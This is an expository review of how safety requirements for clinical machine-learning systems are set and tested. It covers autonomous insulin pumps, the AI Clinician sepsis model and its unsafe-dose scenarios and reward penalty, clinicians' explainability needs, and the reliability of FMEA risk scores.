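In the University of York's *1.3.1 Validation of safety requirements*, the SAM team turned the main themes into high-level requirements. The last column of the table below lists what a tester would still have to find out.

| Concern | Requirement | Still undefined |
|---|---|---|
| Staff feel responsible for the patient and want to stay in charge | Clinicians keep control, for example through a manual override | Who may override which limits, and how fast the pump must respond |
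| Staff lose track of what the pump is doing | Alerts and feedback keep them informed without overloading them | When an alert sounds, and how many are too many |
| Skills fade when the pump does the work | Staff get training and practice in core clinical skills | How often, and to what standard |
| Staff rely on the pump too much | Training covers the limitations of AI | How reliably staff must notice a wrong dose |

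The first two are mainly for the manufacturer and the last two for the hospital. A manufacturer can recommend training but cannot make a hospital release nurses to attend it, so its safety case should not rely on nurses retaining their skills.

The override also needs more thought than the wording suggests. Pumps have hard limits partly to stop a tired nurse from entering ten times the intended rate. Letting the override bypass those limits removes that protection, but otherwise the nurse is not fully in charge.

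The requirement for alerts is less specific than the staff member's remark behind it. The remark described a patient on the highest rate in the insulin regime, 4 millilitres an hour, whose blood sugar was still 25 after 15 minutes, several times the normal level. It was unclear whether the pump should go up to six, eight or twelve, and at what point it should detect that something is wrong. The University of York requirement is only that the design "determine clearly when an alert is raised". An engineer could get much closer to a test by keeping the example: "If the pump has run at the top rate for 15 minutes and blood sugar is still above 20, it shall hold the rate and call the nurse." These numbers may well be wrong, but a diabetes specialist could correct them more easily than a general principle.

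A limit on the total number of alerts would be harder to set. Sujan and colleagues cite an estimate that an intensive-care staff member may hear more than 1,000 alarms in a shift. Each new alert can seem reasonable on its own and still make staff slower to respond to the rest.

### Three ways to analyse the same infusion

The project also applied three methods of analysis to infusions. They were FRAM, SHERPA and NHS Digital's SMART approach, which uses bow-tie diagrams.

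The functional resonance analysis method (FRAM) describes work as a network of functions, such as "order the drug" or "monitor the patient". Each function has six aspects: its input, output, what must be in place before it starts, the resources it needs, what controls it, and time. The output of one function feeds an aspect of another, and analysts look at how the functions vary on an ordinary day. "Resonance" refers to the way small variations can combine into a large effect.

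Furniss and colleagues built a model with 38 functions using roughly monthly meetings between September 2018 and May 2019, two walkthroughs of the process, and demonstrations of the equipment. They found the most variation in how doctors order drugs, how nurses give them, and how nurses check each other.

A doctor giving life support may order a drug aloud and write the prescription afterwards. Two nurses should hear the order if the drug is high-risk, and someone then has to make sure the prescription is written. The automated pump in the interview scenario does not allow for spoken orders, because it starts only when the barcodes match and a spoken order has none. Furniss and colleagues warn that a system that blocks drugs until there is a written prescription could be disastrous in an emergency. A better requirement might be: "The pump shall let a nurse start a drug on the emergency list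 from a spoken order, record who gave the order, and remind staff until a written prescription exists."

The researchers deliberately avoided judging whether variation was good or bad. For example, two nurses are supposed to check an infusion independently, but they often check it together, and sometimes after it has started. One policy requires nurses to stay with their patient, while another requires them to check a colleague's infusion. A joint check saves time and lets the second nurse see how the first is coping, but the second nurse may simply agree with the first. Someone still has to decide whether joint checks are safe enough, and the analysis includes no severity or likelihood ratings to help with that decision.

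The study also examined everyday work less directly than the phrase "work as done" implies. It relied mostly on what clinicians on the project team said in meetings, and one nurse was the most closely involved. Their account is surely closer to practice than the written procedure, but nobody checked it by observing the ward at length.

In SHERPA, the systematic human error reduction and prediction approach, an analyst breaks each task in a job into small steps and compares each step with a standard list of errors, such as leaving an action out or doing the right thing to the wrong object. In the insulin scenario, a nurse could make the second error by connecting the correct syringe to the wrong line. Intensive-care patients often receive 6 to 12 infusions at once, and the barcodes identify the patient, nurse, prescription and syringe, but not the line. The automated pump would not prevent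 this error, though it would prevent several others.

In a bow-tie diagram like the sepsis team's, the undesirable event for the autonomous pump could be a dangerous fall in blood sugar, with causes such as a faulty sensor or an interrupted feed and consequences such as a seizure. Once the barriers are drawn, an analyst can check whether any of them would fail together. If the sensor reads too high, the pump gives more insulin, and a low blood sugar alarm that uses the same sensor does not sound. The hard limit on the insulin rate still helps, and so does a separate blood test by a nurse, if nurses on the ward still do this.

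SHERPA and FRAM can also lead to conflicting conclusions about the same event. If a drug is given before it is prescribed, SHERPA treats this as a step out of order, for which the obvious remedy is to make it impossible, while FRAM treats it as an adaptation that may save a life. An engineer who had used only SHERPA could therefore write the requirement that Furniss and colleagues warn against. But they had set ordinary slips aside, so their analysis would not have found the misconnected line.

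Few projects seem to study the surrounding work. *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments* (Preston, Sujan and Habli, 2025) reviewed 22 projects from the programme that funded SAM. Consulting stakeholders was among the most common ways of taking people into account, but the review credits only one project, on ambulance calls, with a method for understanding the wider work system. The count should probably be two, because SAM was one of the 22 and its FRAM model is such a method.

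### Clinicians who could not say what they needed

The staff in the SAM interviews knew infusion pumps well, but it is harder to ask people what explanations they want from a machine-learning model if they have never used one. Sporsem, Finserås and Strümke (2025), in *Clinicians don't know what explanations they need*, followed a team at a Norwegian hospital that was building an application to predict cerebral palsy, a movement disorder caused by damage to the developing brain. The model gives a risk score from a three-minute video of a baby. Its developers used 557 videos that one clinician had collected over 17 years, 418 for training and the rest for testing.

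Even highly skilled clinicians usually can't make a confident diagnosis before seven months, and one called the assessment a "gut feeling". Researchers had spent years trying to explain the model's inner workings without satisfying clinicians. The application team then interviewed clinicians about what they would need to trust it. The clinicians struggled to picture what such a model could do, so they couldn't give informed answers. The team still learned about their work and got some ideas to test.

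The head of the clinic allowed the team to try the application during examinations of ten babies. To limit any effect on care, clinicians saw the prediction only after they had decided on treatment. One researcher wore scrubs and observed the clinicians for 40 hours.

The first version showed only a risk score. It gave one baby a risk of 1%, but Hanne, a physiotherapist, and two colleagues had seen slightly worrying signs, and she planned to call the child back in three months. Such a confident score troubled her, and she asked whether she could see what the model had detected in the video. The team took this to mean that she wanted to know which moments had affected the score. Two weeks later, the team had a graph of the predicted risk for each five-second segment of the video.

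The second baby scored 8%, and the graph showed signs of cerebral palsy in the last 30 seconds. Hanne and a colleague examined those seconds closely and pointed out a clenched fist and the position of a foot. The graph did not show why the model had flagged those seconds. To the developers' surprise, the two accepted this, because they could now compare the model's output with their own assessment. A later paper on the project, *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice* (2026), covers 18 months and reaches much the same conclusion.

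Anyone can test the requirement "Show the predicted risk for each five-second interval", which the interviews had not produced. But the study measured trust informally and did not measure accuracy. Two clinicians who knew where to look found suspicious movements there, and they might have found some in another half-minute if the graph had highlighted it. If the model had scored a baby wrongly, the same graph could have made the mistake more convincing. Deciding first protected clinicians from this during the trial, so that order should probably be a requirement too.

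*Exploring the Requirements of Clinicians for Explainable AI Decision Support Systems* (Clark, Wragg and colleagues, 2024) seems at first to contradict the Norwegian finding. The researchers interviewed four nurses and three resident doctors from an intensive-care unit in Bristol, in two online groups for about 35 minutes each. Participants discussed two fictional patients and had no AI system to try, yet they made many requests. They wanted a short summary with more detail on demand, inside software they already used. One doctor suggested grouping a patient's problems by organ system, as doctors do in their heads. Another would trust a list of factors that supported sending a patient to a ward more than a recommendation alone.

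Most of these requests came from how they already worked, which they knew well. They explained that a blood pressure that is normal for one patient can be abnormal for another, and that a doctor has to stand at the end of the bed and look at the patient. Like Hanne, they also wanted evidence they could weigh for themselves. Interviews can therefore show what an explanation is for, even when nobody present can design it.

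Interviews are a poor guide to how people will behave. One nurse thought colleagues would accept advice more readily if the system offered "options available to you" instead of telling them what they should do. A doctor in the same group feared that seeing three options would stop them from thinking of a fourth. Another doctor doubted that bad advice would be much of a problem, because the team would "respectfully ignore" it. Automation bias is a reason to doubt that prediction. A simulated ward round with a few deliberately wrong recommendations would test it better than another interview.

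### Imagined systems and small samples

Some problems appear only when people use a system at work. Reinmund, Kunze and Jirotka (2026), in *Sociotechnical Challenges of Machine Learning in Healthcare and Social Welfare*, combined more than 100 hours of observation and 53 interviews at an English fall-prevention programme with practitioner workshops and a review of 22 studies. They identified 11 kinds of mismatch between machine-learning tools and care.

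In the programme itself, people used the factors that had most influenced a prediction to try to work out what help an older person should get. The model had learned which factors are associated with falls, many of which a care service could not change. At a hospital in one of the reviewed studies, clinicians rarely saw the medical histories that a tool produced, because overworked nurses had no time to print and deliver them. People interviewed about explanations would be unlikely to predict this problem.

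In the Bristol work, Clark and colleagues recommend that systems present explanations alongside "end-of-bed" information, such as how a patient looks and behaves. Reinmund and colleagues' findings cast doubt on this recommendation, because somebody would have to enter that information, and extra data entry is another of the 11 mismatches they describe.

Patients can find it even harder to comment on a system they have never seen. Rajpura and Meena (2026), in *From Dyad to Triad*, studied what explanations people would want from a brain-computer interface used in rehabilitation. They worked with three stroke survivors, two of whom had moderate to severe difficulty with language, and three caregivers. The researchers showed videos, compared the AI's states to familiar systems, used invented characters for sensitive subjects, allowed extra time and offered choices between two answers. These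 methods let in people whom an ordinary interview would exclude, but a choice between two answers risks leaving out whatever the researchers did not think of.

These samples are all small, and some have gaps. The only person listed as a doctor among SAM's 13 hospital staff was a trainee anaesthetist, and the Bristol interviews included no consultants, who generally have the final say on treatment. The Norwegian team designed its graph for three clinicians. Samples this small can reveal a hazard, because one nurse can notice a real problem that everyone else has missed, but they can't show how common a problem is or which of two conflicting preferences a design should follow. The SAM interviews took place in 2019, years before most people had used a system like ChatGPT, so attitudes may have changed a lot.

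A team can get reactions to something more concrete without building the whole system. An air-traffic project that Preston and colleagues reviewed used the "Wizard of Oz" method, in which a hidden person plays the part of the machine. For the insulin pump, a pharmacist in the next room could control the rate for a simulated patient and at some point set it too high. The team could then time how long nurses take to notice, with and without an alert, and use those times to put a number in the requirement.

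## From scientific knowledge to limits a model can be tested against

Physiology and published research can also supply numbers for a requirement, but someone has to choose what to measure and what limit to set. Doctors agree that low blood pressure damages organs, because too little blood reaches them. An engineer still needs to know how low is too low, and which doses would be wrong for a patient below that limit. Festor and colleagues made these choices for the AI Clinician and then counted how often its recommendations violated the limits they had set.

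### Four scenarios for sepsis treatment

The team wrote scenarios for underdosing and overdosing of fluid and vasopressors, drawing on the literature and on expert clinicians, who refined the scenarios over several rounds. The scenarios use mean arterial pressure (MAP), the average pressure in the arteries over a heartbeat, measured in millimetres of mercury. Two also use central venous pressure (CVP), the pressure in the large veins near the heart, as a rough sign of how much fluid is in the circulation.

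| Scenario | Patient | Unsafe decision | Times patients met the condition | Times clinicians made the unsafe decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | MAP below 55 | No vasopressor, and fluids at 20 ml/hour or less | 29,089 | 15,630 (53.7%) |
| B | MAP above 95 | Vasopressor above 0.65 micrograms/kg/minute | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
| C | MAP 55 or less, CVP 5 or less | No fluids | 661 | 356 (53.8%) |
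| D | MAP 75 or more, CVP 15 or more, over 10 litres of fluid accumulated | Fluids above 240 ml/hour | 9,409 | 3,517 (37.4%) |

In A and C, the patients' organs may fail for lack of blood flow. In B, excessive pressure can cause bleeding or a stroke. In D, more fluid builds up in a patient who probably already has too much.

The limits also depended on what the hospital had recorded. Festor and colleagues call CVP a poor proxy for fluid volume, but the data contained no better one. They left out hazards that are harder to define, such as giving extra fluid to someone with heart failure. None of the four scenarios covers the sudden dose changes that Jia and colleagues had tested.

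### Counting unsafe decisions

The team compared clinicians' decisions with the model's recommendations at 984,269 decision points in MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records. Clinicians made one of the unsafe decisions 21,489 times, and the model recommended one 20,079 times. The clinicians' counts in the table add up to 22,489, which is 1,000 more than the published total. Some decisions probably fell under two scenarios, which may explain the gap.

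For each scenario, a z-test asked whether the difference between clinicians and model could be due to chance:

z = (p_AI − p_human) / √(2p(1 − p)/N)

Here p_AI and p_human are the two rates of unsafe decisions, p is their average, and N is the number of times patients met the condition. If the underlying rates were equal, z would fall outside ±1.96 only about 5% of the time. The model did significantly better in A, B and D, and the difference in C was not significant. Because doctors have no agreed cut-off for low or high blood pressure, the team repeated the tests over a range of thresholds and got the same pattern.

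With this many decisions, even a small difference is statistically significant. The overall totals give a z of about −7, yet the model's advantage is only 1.4 decisions per thousand. Scenario C, by contrast, has only 661 cases, so the test would miss a gap of less than about five percentage points. Its result therefore does not show that the model and the clinicians were equally safe.

The test also assumes that decisions are independent, although each patient contributes many of them. If a doctor deliberately tolerated a low pressure all day, the test counts that one judgement many times. The p-values therefore probably make the results look more certain than they are, and a test that grouped decisions by patient would be more trustworthy.

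### A penalty of 30 points

The original reward depended only on whether the patient was alive 90 days after admission to intensive care. Festor and colleagues subtracted 30 points for every recorded decision that matched one of the scenarios. They then retrained the model with Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the total future reward of each action from recorded sequences of decisions.

| Decision-maker | Unsafe decisions | Share of all decisions | Compared with clinicians |
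|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 21,489 | 2.18% | – |
| Original model | 20,079 | 2.04% | 6.6% fewer |
| Retrained model | 18,929 | 1.92% | 11.9% fewer |

The penalty removed only 1,150 of the original model's unsafe recommendations, just under 6%. One likely reason is that the AI Clinician recommends a single combination of doses for each of its 750 patient states. Patients with pressures of 53 and 58 may share a state, and the model would then recommend the same doses for both. The counts come from the training data, so the retrained model might do worse with new patients.

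The team found the figure of 30 by trial and error, and report that it was necessary and sufficient to change the model's policy. They chose it for its effect on the model's behaviour, so it may not reflect the harm to a patient. In effect, the penalty sets how much an unsafe dose counts relative to a death. The penalty is the same in all four scenarios and applies each time, so the model loses 150 points if a patient's low blood pressure goes untreated at five decision points. *ABC'S of AI* criticises the OVISS vasopressin model on similar grounds. The OVISS developers set the penalty for a death at 20 points and the reward for lowering the norepinephrine dose at 1 point, without calibrating either against evidence, and many small rewards can come to dominate the policy. A team could instead train models with several different penalties and ask clinicians to choose among the results.

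Festor and colleagues concluded that the added safety reduced performance only slightly. The policy's estimated value fell from 99.5 to 90, while the clinicians' was about 0. But they point out that the penalties alone lower the score. The drop therefore combines the effect of the penalties with any real loss of survival, and these figures aren't enough to determine how large that loss is.

### What the doctors may have known

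Either intensive-care doctors left dangerously low blood pressure untreated more than half the time, or scenario A is not a fair test because the threshold leaves out something the doctors knew.

To investigate, the team trained another set of models to predict when clinicians would make an "unsafe" decision. In scenario A, these decisions were more common for patients with less organ failure, no sedation and low lactate, a substance that tends to build up when tissues are short of oxygen. Doctors may have chosen to tolerate low blood pressure in patients who were otherwise fairly well. Some patients were probably also near the end of life, although the team had tried to exclude anyone whose doctors had limited or withdrawn treatment. Including these patients raises the number of "unsafe" decisions attributed to clinicians, and the model also learns from their records.

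Scenario B also has exceptions, since doctors sometimes raise blood pressure on purpose after bleeding around the brain. In scenario D, the evidence points more towards poor practice. Doctors often gave large volumes of fluid to patients who were producing little urine, a common response that may do harm without helping the kidneys. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, who developed the AI Clinician, had already complained about this habit in a 2019 reply to critics, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They wrote that experienced clinicians often warn junior colleagues against "making the numbers look good".

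Festor and colleagues did not examine whether patients fared worse after the decisions they had labelled unsafe. This comparison would be difficult because doctors treat sicker patients differently. A simpler check would be to give independent clinicians the full notes for a few hundred scenario A cases and ask whether they would have treated the low pressure. Their answers would give a rough estimate of how many of the 15,630 decisions had a good reason behind them.

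Doctors also disagree about the threshold. Komorowski and colleagues accepted that the recommended target was 65, but noted that randomised trials had found no difference in mortality between blood pressure targets. They thought the best target probably varies between patients and over time. Scenario A's limit of 55 is well below 65, so it already allows for a good deal of disagreement. This makes the 53.7% harder to explain by the choice of threshold alone.

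*Exploring the Integration of AI in Sepsis Management* (Micocci, Kettley-Linsell et al., 2024) reports that staff at three London hospitals said the targets of treatment were unclear. When shown the AI Clinician's advice for one patient, a junior nurse objected to the extra fluid because of the risk of overload. The case notes gave the patient's fluid balance as 6, presumably in litres. Scenario D would have passed this advice, because it applies only when the fluid balance is above 10.

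The evidence is still changing. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign* (2026) contains 129 statements, 46 of them on matters the 2021 guidelines did not address. Morgenstern's *ARISE FLUIDS* (2026) appraises a randomised trial that compared early vasopressors and restricted fluids with larger volumes of fluid. Engineers who take a threshold from the literature should record its source and date so that a reviewer can tell when newer evidence has superseded it.

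### Clinicians as the benchmark

Requiring a model to make no more unsafe decisions than clinicians do avoids the need to choose an absolute number, but it works badly if the count of clinicians' errors includes decisions that were right. Suppose, for illustration, that clinicians had good reasons for 12,000 of the 15,630 decisions counted as unsafe in scenario A, leaving only 3,630 real mistakes. A model with 14,000 breaches would still look safer than the clinicians. But the model has no access to the clinicians' reasons, so many of its breaches could involve patients who needed treatment.

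An average can also hide poor results in the hardest cases. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) tested a different sepsis model on the records of 6,928 patients. The model's estimated value was 2.97 points higher than the clinicians' overall (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 4.61), but 2.98 points lower for patients with abnormal results in several organ systems. This shortfall could be due to chance, but the model's advantage was significantly smaller for these patients than for the rest. A benchmark should therefore apply to difficult groups separately as well as to all patients together.

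Doctors also vary too much to provide one clear standard. Sivaraman and colleagues gave 228 American critical-care physicians complex cases for which five sepsis experts had rated every possible treatment. Without the model's advice, the physicians chose an optimal treatment 47.1% of the time. Together they picked an average of 7.7 different treatments per case, out of 14 to 16 options. Matching the typical doctor would be a low standard here, and the public may be less forgiving of a machine's errors than of a doctor's.

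The same experiment suggests comparing care with the tool to care without it, instead of comparing the tool to a doctor. Physicians who saw a single recommendation chose an optimal treatment 56.3% of the time, but would have done so only 31.8% of the time if they had always followed it. Many made small changes to poor advice and arrived at a better plan. Their advantage over physicians without advice was not statistically significant, so the experiment does not establish that the tool improves care. But testing the model alone would have made the decisions physicians reached with it look much worse than they were.

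### The limits of old records

Researchers usually estimate a treatment policy's value by giving weight to the cases in which doctors happened to do what the policy recommends. Critics of the AI Clinician found that, by this method, a policy of giving no drugs at all often scored better than the doctors. Komorowski and colleagues replied that the method then counted only the healthiest patients, those who had received no drugs, and that their own model avoided this problem because it recommended more vasopressor than doctors gave. Their reply deals with that example, but the model could improve care or make it worse only where it disagrees with the doctors, and they accept that little can be inferred about those cases.

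The counts of unsafe decisions avoid this difficulty because they only compare a dose with a rule. But the patients in the records had reached their condition under the doctors' treatment. If the model had chosen the doses, more or fewer patients might have reached a dangerously low blood pressure, and the old records can't show which.

The records can also show events in the wrong order, because researchers commonly group them into fixed periods, often four hours for sepsis. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, examined real records of insulin infusions. When a glucose reading and the insulin adjustment that followed it fell in the same period, grouping reversed their apparent order more than 70% of the time, so the reading looked like a result of the adjustment. Similar errors could affect scenario A, where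 a doctor might treat low pressure within minutes but the treatment could appear in the next period.

Frost and colleagues then trained models on 30 virtual patients with diabetes. Evaluation on grouped data predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than the models achieved when treating the virtual patients. All the models trained on four-hour periods did worse than the simulated clinician whose decisions they had learned from. The simulation is simpler than sepsis, and its decision times were random, so the size of the error may be different for sepsis. Still, 45 of the 50 healthcare studies that Frost and colleagues reviewed had relied only on past records.

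Only a little work on the AI Clinician has gone beyond old records. The Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1* describes a passive evaluation in the system's working environment, which ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Passive Evaluation in Operational Environment of the AI Clinician Decision Support System* lists as still enrolling. *AI Clinician XP2* is a study of the system running in real time, with a planned 64 patients. Its registry entry, last updated in February 2023, lists the study's status as unknown.

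The developers have also tested whether doctors would catch unsafe recommendations. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, put 38 intensive-care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin and a member of the research team playing the nurse. Each doctor saw six patients, and the researchers made up unsafe recommendations for two of them. The doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations, or 92% counting those where they asked for a second opinion. They also stopped 29% of the safe ones.

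These figures are probably optimistic. The unsafe doses were extreme, the doctors had no time pressure, and the researchers had told them that nobody had yet evaluated the system prospectively. According to *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, doctors who piloted the cases agreed with 93% of the safe and unsafe labels. The scenarios for the AI Clinician would benefit from a similar check.

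### When the formula does not match the intention

People can also make mistakes when they turn a medical fact into a formula. In *Towards Developing Safety Assurance Cases for Learning-Enabled Medical Cyber-Physical Systems*, Bagheri, Lamp and colleagues (2022) trained a network to predict blood glucose 30 minutes ahead for an automatic insulin system. Its average error was 3.03 mg/dL, well below the limit of 12. They also wrote physiological requirements, such as that insulin lowers glucose, and checked the network against them using formal verification, which searches a whole range of inputs for any case that breaks a rule. At first the network violated every property they checked.

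Bagheri and colleagues took this as evidence that a low average error does not show that a network has learned physiology. They are right in general, but at least one of their formulas is also faulty. To express the delay before insulin acts, it requires predicted glucose to stay outside the normal range until the last step and then enter it, so a patient whose glucose was normal throughout would violate it. They then narrowed the inputs and adjusted the thresholds by trial and error until more properties held, though they acknowledged that setting the thresholds requires advice from physicians. Thresholds found this way describe what the network does and may have little to do with what a patient can safely tolerate.

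Imrie and colleagues offer a partial remedy in AMLAS-RL, their version of AMLAS for reinforcement learning. Because these models typically learn by acting in a simulator, AMLAS-RL replaces the usual data sets with three plans: one for training, one for the developers' own tests and one for verification. An independent team writes the verification plan, which the developers don't see, and looks for conditions in which the model fails.

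The example is a simulated delivery vehicle. A guideword study suggested that about 20 time steps in unsafe zones could put the goods at substantial risk, and that figure became one of three limits.

| Test | Reached the goal | Average steps in unsafe zones | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | At least 60% | 20 | At most 10% |
| Developers' 1,000 trials | 60.2% | 15.94 | 7.56% |
| Verifiers' 500 random trials | 60.8% | 15.51 | 5.4% |
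| Verifiers' 250 trials starting near the obstacle | 57.6% | 23.48 | 7.6% |

The vehicle passed the general tests but broke two limits when it started near the obstacle, and Imrie and colleagues advise returning to the planning stage. An equivalent test for the AI Clinician would use new patients with blood pressures close to 55, or with several failing organs.

The passing results are weaker evidence that the requirements are met than they appear. A rate of 60.2% in 1,000 trials has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so the true rate could easily be below 60%. The requirement on unsafe zones limits how many steps each mission can spend in them, but the test measures only the average across missions. If half the missions spent 5 steps in the zones and half spent 27, the average would be 16, but half the missions would break the limit.

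The formal version of the vehicle example also contains an error. Imrie and colleagues number a collision as state 2 and reaching the goal as state 3, then swap the two in their formulas. Read literally, the formulas require a collision in at least 60% of missions and success in no more than 10%. The reported results show that the team checked the intended properties, but a clinician who approved the wording of a requirement could miss such an error by never looking at the formula. Engineers could guard against this by working out a few concrete cases from the formula and asking the clinician whether each should pass.

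Imrie and colleagues also suggest a "shield" that replaces an unsafe action with a predefined safe one. Unlike the 30-point penalty, a shield could remove every breach of scenario A. But it would also recommend treatment for patients whose doctors had good reason to wait, and someone would have to define a safe dose for all of them.

### From tolerated harm to a tolerable miss rate

Experts can sometimes state how much harm is tolerable more easily than how accurate a model must be. Engineers can then calculate the required accuracy from the tolerable harm. In a hypothetical example, a hospital's scans contain 50 cancers a year. A model reads each scan first, and a radiologist checks the ones it marks as clear. The hospital tolerates an average of one missed cancer a year.

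Let m be the share of cancers the model misses and c the share of those misses that the radiologist catches. The requirement is then:

50 × m × (1 − c) ≤ 1, so m ≤ 1 / (50 × (1 − c))

If the radiologist catches 80% of the model's misses, the model may miss at most 10% of cancers, or five a year, four of which the radiologist would catch. If the radiologist catches only 40%, the limit falls to about 3.3%.

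Showing that a model meets the stricter limit also takes more evidence. A model with a true miss rate of m would detect all n cancers in a test with probability (1 − m)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below the limit, n must be large enough that this probability is at most 5% when m equals the limit.

| Radiologist catches | Model may miss at most | Cancers needed with no misses | Cancers needed with one miss |
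|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 40% | 3.3% | 89 | 141 |

The hospital would need nearly two years of its own cases to collect 89 cancers. The small test would also reject many good models. A model that misses 5% of cancers, half the permitted rate, would catch all 29 only about 23% of the time.

The result depends heavily on c, the share of the model's misses that the radiologist catches, which the hospital may not know. It can be much lower than the share of all cancers the radiologist finds when reading alone. The model and the radiologist may overlook the same faint tumours, and a radiologist who has just seen "clear" on the screen may look less closely. Even after the careful experiment in the simulated ward, the 95% confidence interval for the share of unsafe advice that doctors stopped ran from 75% to 91%. If the radiologist's catch rate were equally uncertain, the limit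 on the model could be anywhere from 8% to 22%, and a cautious team would use 8%.

"One a year" also needs a definition. If it means an average, there is still about a 26% chance of two or more missed cancers in any given year. If the experts meant that a year should almost never have two, the model has to meet a much stricter limit.

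## How reliable experts' experience and estimates are

If a hospital had no records of how often its radiologists catch a model's misses, it would have to ask them for an estimate, and they would answer largely from the cases they remember. Experience also affects which hazards people think of. For *Exploring the Notion of Hazards for Health IT* (2017), Habli, White and colleagues held three one-day workshops on how people look for hazards in NHS software, such as electronic prescribing systems. The 34 participants were 19 clinicians, 12 engineers, two researchers and one patient representative. The team then reviewed the safety case reports of 20 systems, written to meet the NHS safety standards.

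Clinicians concentrated on problems they had already seen, while engineers were more comfortable imagining problems that a new system might cause. A machine-learning project needs both kinds of input. The consultant at the sepsis workshop had presumably never seen a model recommend a sudden jump in vasopressor dose, but any intensive-care doctor knows what such a jump can do to a patient.

The two professions also disagreed about what counts as a hazard. Engineers listed many events, such as delays in care, that clinicians regarded as matters of quality because they happen often and staff expect to recover from them. A delay is a hazard in the sense used here, because it can hurt a patient if nothing controls it. The clinicians were probably assuming that someone would notice the delay and catch up. That control belongs in the hazard log too, because new software could remove it, for instance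 by hiding the list of waiting patients that staff used to check.

Many entries in the hazard logs were either too technical, such as "network unavailability", which doesn't mention the patient, or too vague, such as "wrong prescription", which doesn't mention the ward or the software. Hospitals often took over the manufacturer's log without adapting it, and participants complained that the work came late and fell to one clinician. Habli and colleagues don't report how many participants held each view. They also chose people who understood both clinical work and engineering, so the gap between ordinary clinicians and engineers may well be wider than the one they found.

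### Multiplying three scores

Hospitals commonly turn this kind of experience into numbers with failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the method used in the radiotherapy study in which language models suggested extra failures. A team scores each failure for severity, occurrence and detectability, where a high detectability score means the failure is hard to notice. The team multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number, and usually deals with the failures with the highest numbers first.

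Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, explain why the multiplication is unsound. The scores put failures in order but do not measure the distance between them. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but nobody has established that it is twice as bad. They illustrate the trouble with two failures that have the same risk priority number:

| Severity | Occurrence | Detectability | Risk priority number | If severity rises by one point |
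|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 192 | 256 |
| 8 | 3 | 8 | 192 | 216 |

The two failures tie, even though the second does much more damage when it happens. If the team then decides it rated both severities one point too low, the milder failure moves well ahead.

### Two teams, the same antibiotics

The scores would still be of some use if different teams arrived at roughly the same ones. In 2009, Shebl and colleagues recruited two teams from two hospitals in the same NHS trust and had each analyse the use of vancomycin and gentamicin, two antibiotics. Westgard (2012), in *Is Risk Analysis Reliable?*, sets out the results:

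| | Team 1 | Team 2 | In common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | About 50 | About 50 | 17 |
| Causes | 21 | 32 | 10 |
| Recommendations | 26 | 39 | 9 |
| Total of the risk priority numbers | 1,165 | 4,518 | – |

The teams also disagreed on the five most serious failures. Real differences between the hospitals could explain some of the disagreement, but it is hard to believe that one was nearly four times as dangerous as the other. The result also makes the language models' scores in the radiotherapy study look less bad, since they averaged about three times the experts' scores, a smaller gap than the one between these two teams of hospital staff.

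Shebl and colleagues then compared the teams' work with the trust's incident reports. Over three years, staff had reported 22 relevant incidents, and nine were of types the teams had not listed. Seven of the nine were omitted doses, the most commonly reported problem. Omission is the first guideword in SHARD, so a guideword workshop would have had to consider it.

The teams also expected most failures to happen at least once a month, whereas staff who reported similar incidents mostly expected a repeat about once a year. This difference is weaker evidence against the teams' estimates than it seems, because hospital staff report only some of the errors they see, and 22 reports are too few to establish a true rate. But underreporting can't explain why the teams overlooked the omitted doses.

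In *A bi-institutional multi-disciplinary failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA)* (Ahmed, Bossenberger and colleagues, 2021), staff at two American cancer centres drew up one list of 87 possible failures for a machine that irradiates the whole body, and 13 of them then scored it. Because both centres scored the same list, their rankings could not differ just because they had listed different failures. Only six failures appeared in both centres' top 20. Two lists of 20 picked at random from 87 would share between four and five on average (20 × 20 / 87 ≈ 4.6), so the top 20s overlapped hardly more than chance would predict.

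Ahmed and colleagues attribute this mainly to differences in how the centres work. One centre, for example, measures the dose on the patient's body during treatment, and the other has stopped. Such differences may be part of the explanation, but the professions also differed within one centre, where the physicists' risk priority numbers averaged 81.6 and the radiation therapists' 9.6. A hospital will apparently get much higher risk scores if physicists do the scoring than if therapists do.

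### Checking an estimate against records

Hospitals can test some of these estimates if they check the same work twice. Kim, Juneja and Viscariello (2024), in *A method for empirically validating FMEA RPN scores*, looked at dose calculation errors in radiotherapy plans at their own clinic. Physicists check each plan before treatment and again in the first week. The first check caught eight errors (N₁) and the second caught two more (N₂). If both checks catch the same share e of the errors that reach them, and N₀ is the true number of errors, then:

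N₁ = N₀ × e and N₂ = (N₀ − N₁) × e

Solving these gives e = 1 − N₂/N₁ = 75%, and N₀ = N₁²/(N₁ − N₂) = 64/6, or about 11. One error therefore probably got past both checks. Eleven errors in 2,358 plans is about 0.5%, roughly three times the 0.15% that an expert task group estimated by consensus.

The experts may have been right about other clinics, and ten recorded errors is a small sample. The method also needs two checks of about equal quality. If the physicists are less thorough the second time, the formula underestimates how many errors get through. The method would not suit a model followed by a radiologist, because there is no reason to expect the two to catch equal shares of the errors.

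### What the discussion is worth

Shebl and colleagues think hospitals should keep using FMEA, which they consider a useful way for a mixed team to understand a process. They have some evidence for this: one of them followed pharmacists on the wards for two weeks and found the same main steps that both teams had drawn. *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (Shebl, Franklin and colleagues, 2018) reports interviews with 21 British hospital staff. Most praised the structure and the mixed team, while others criticised the method as subjective.

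This defence is reasonable, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence against the scores. Twenty of the 21 interviewees were pharmacists, and the fact that they liked the meetings does not show that patients came to less harm. The meetings also add to the staff time an analysis takes, which the same researchers, quoted by Westgard, estimate at about 96 hours. If the discussion is the valuable part, a team could spend fewer of those hours on scoring.

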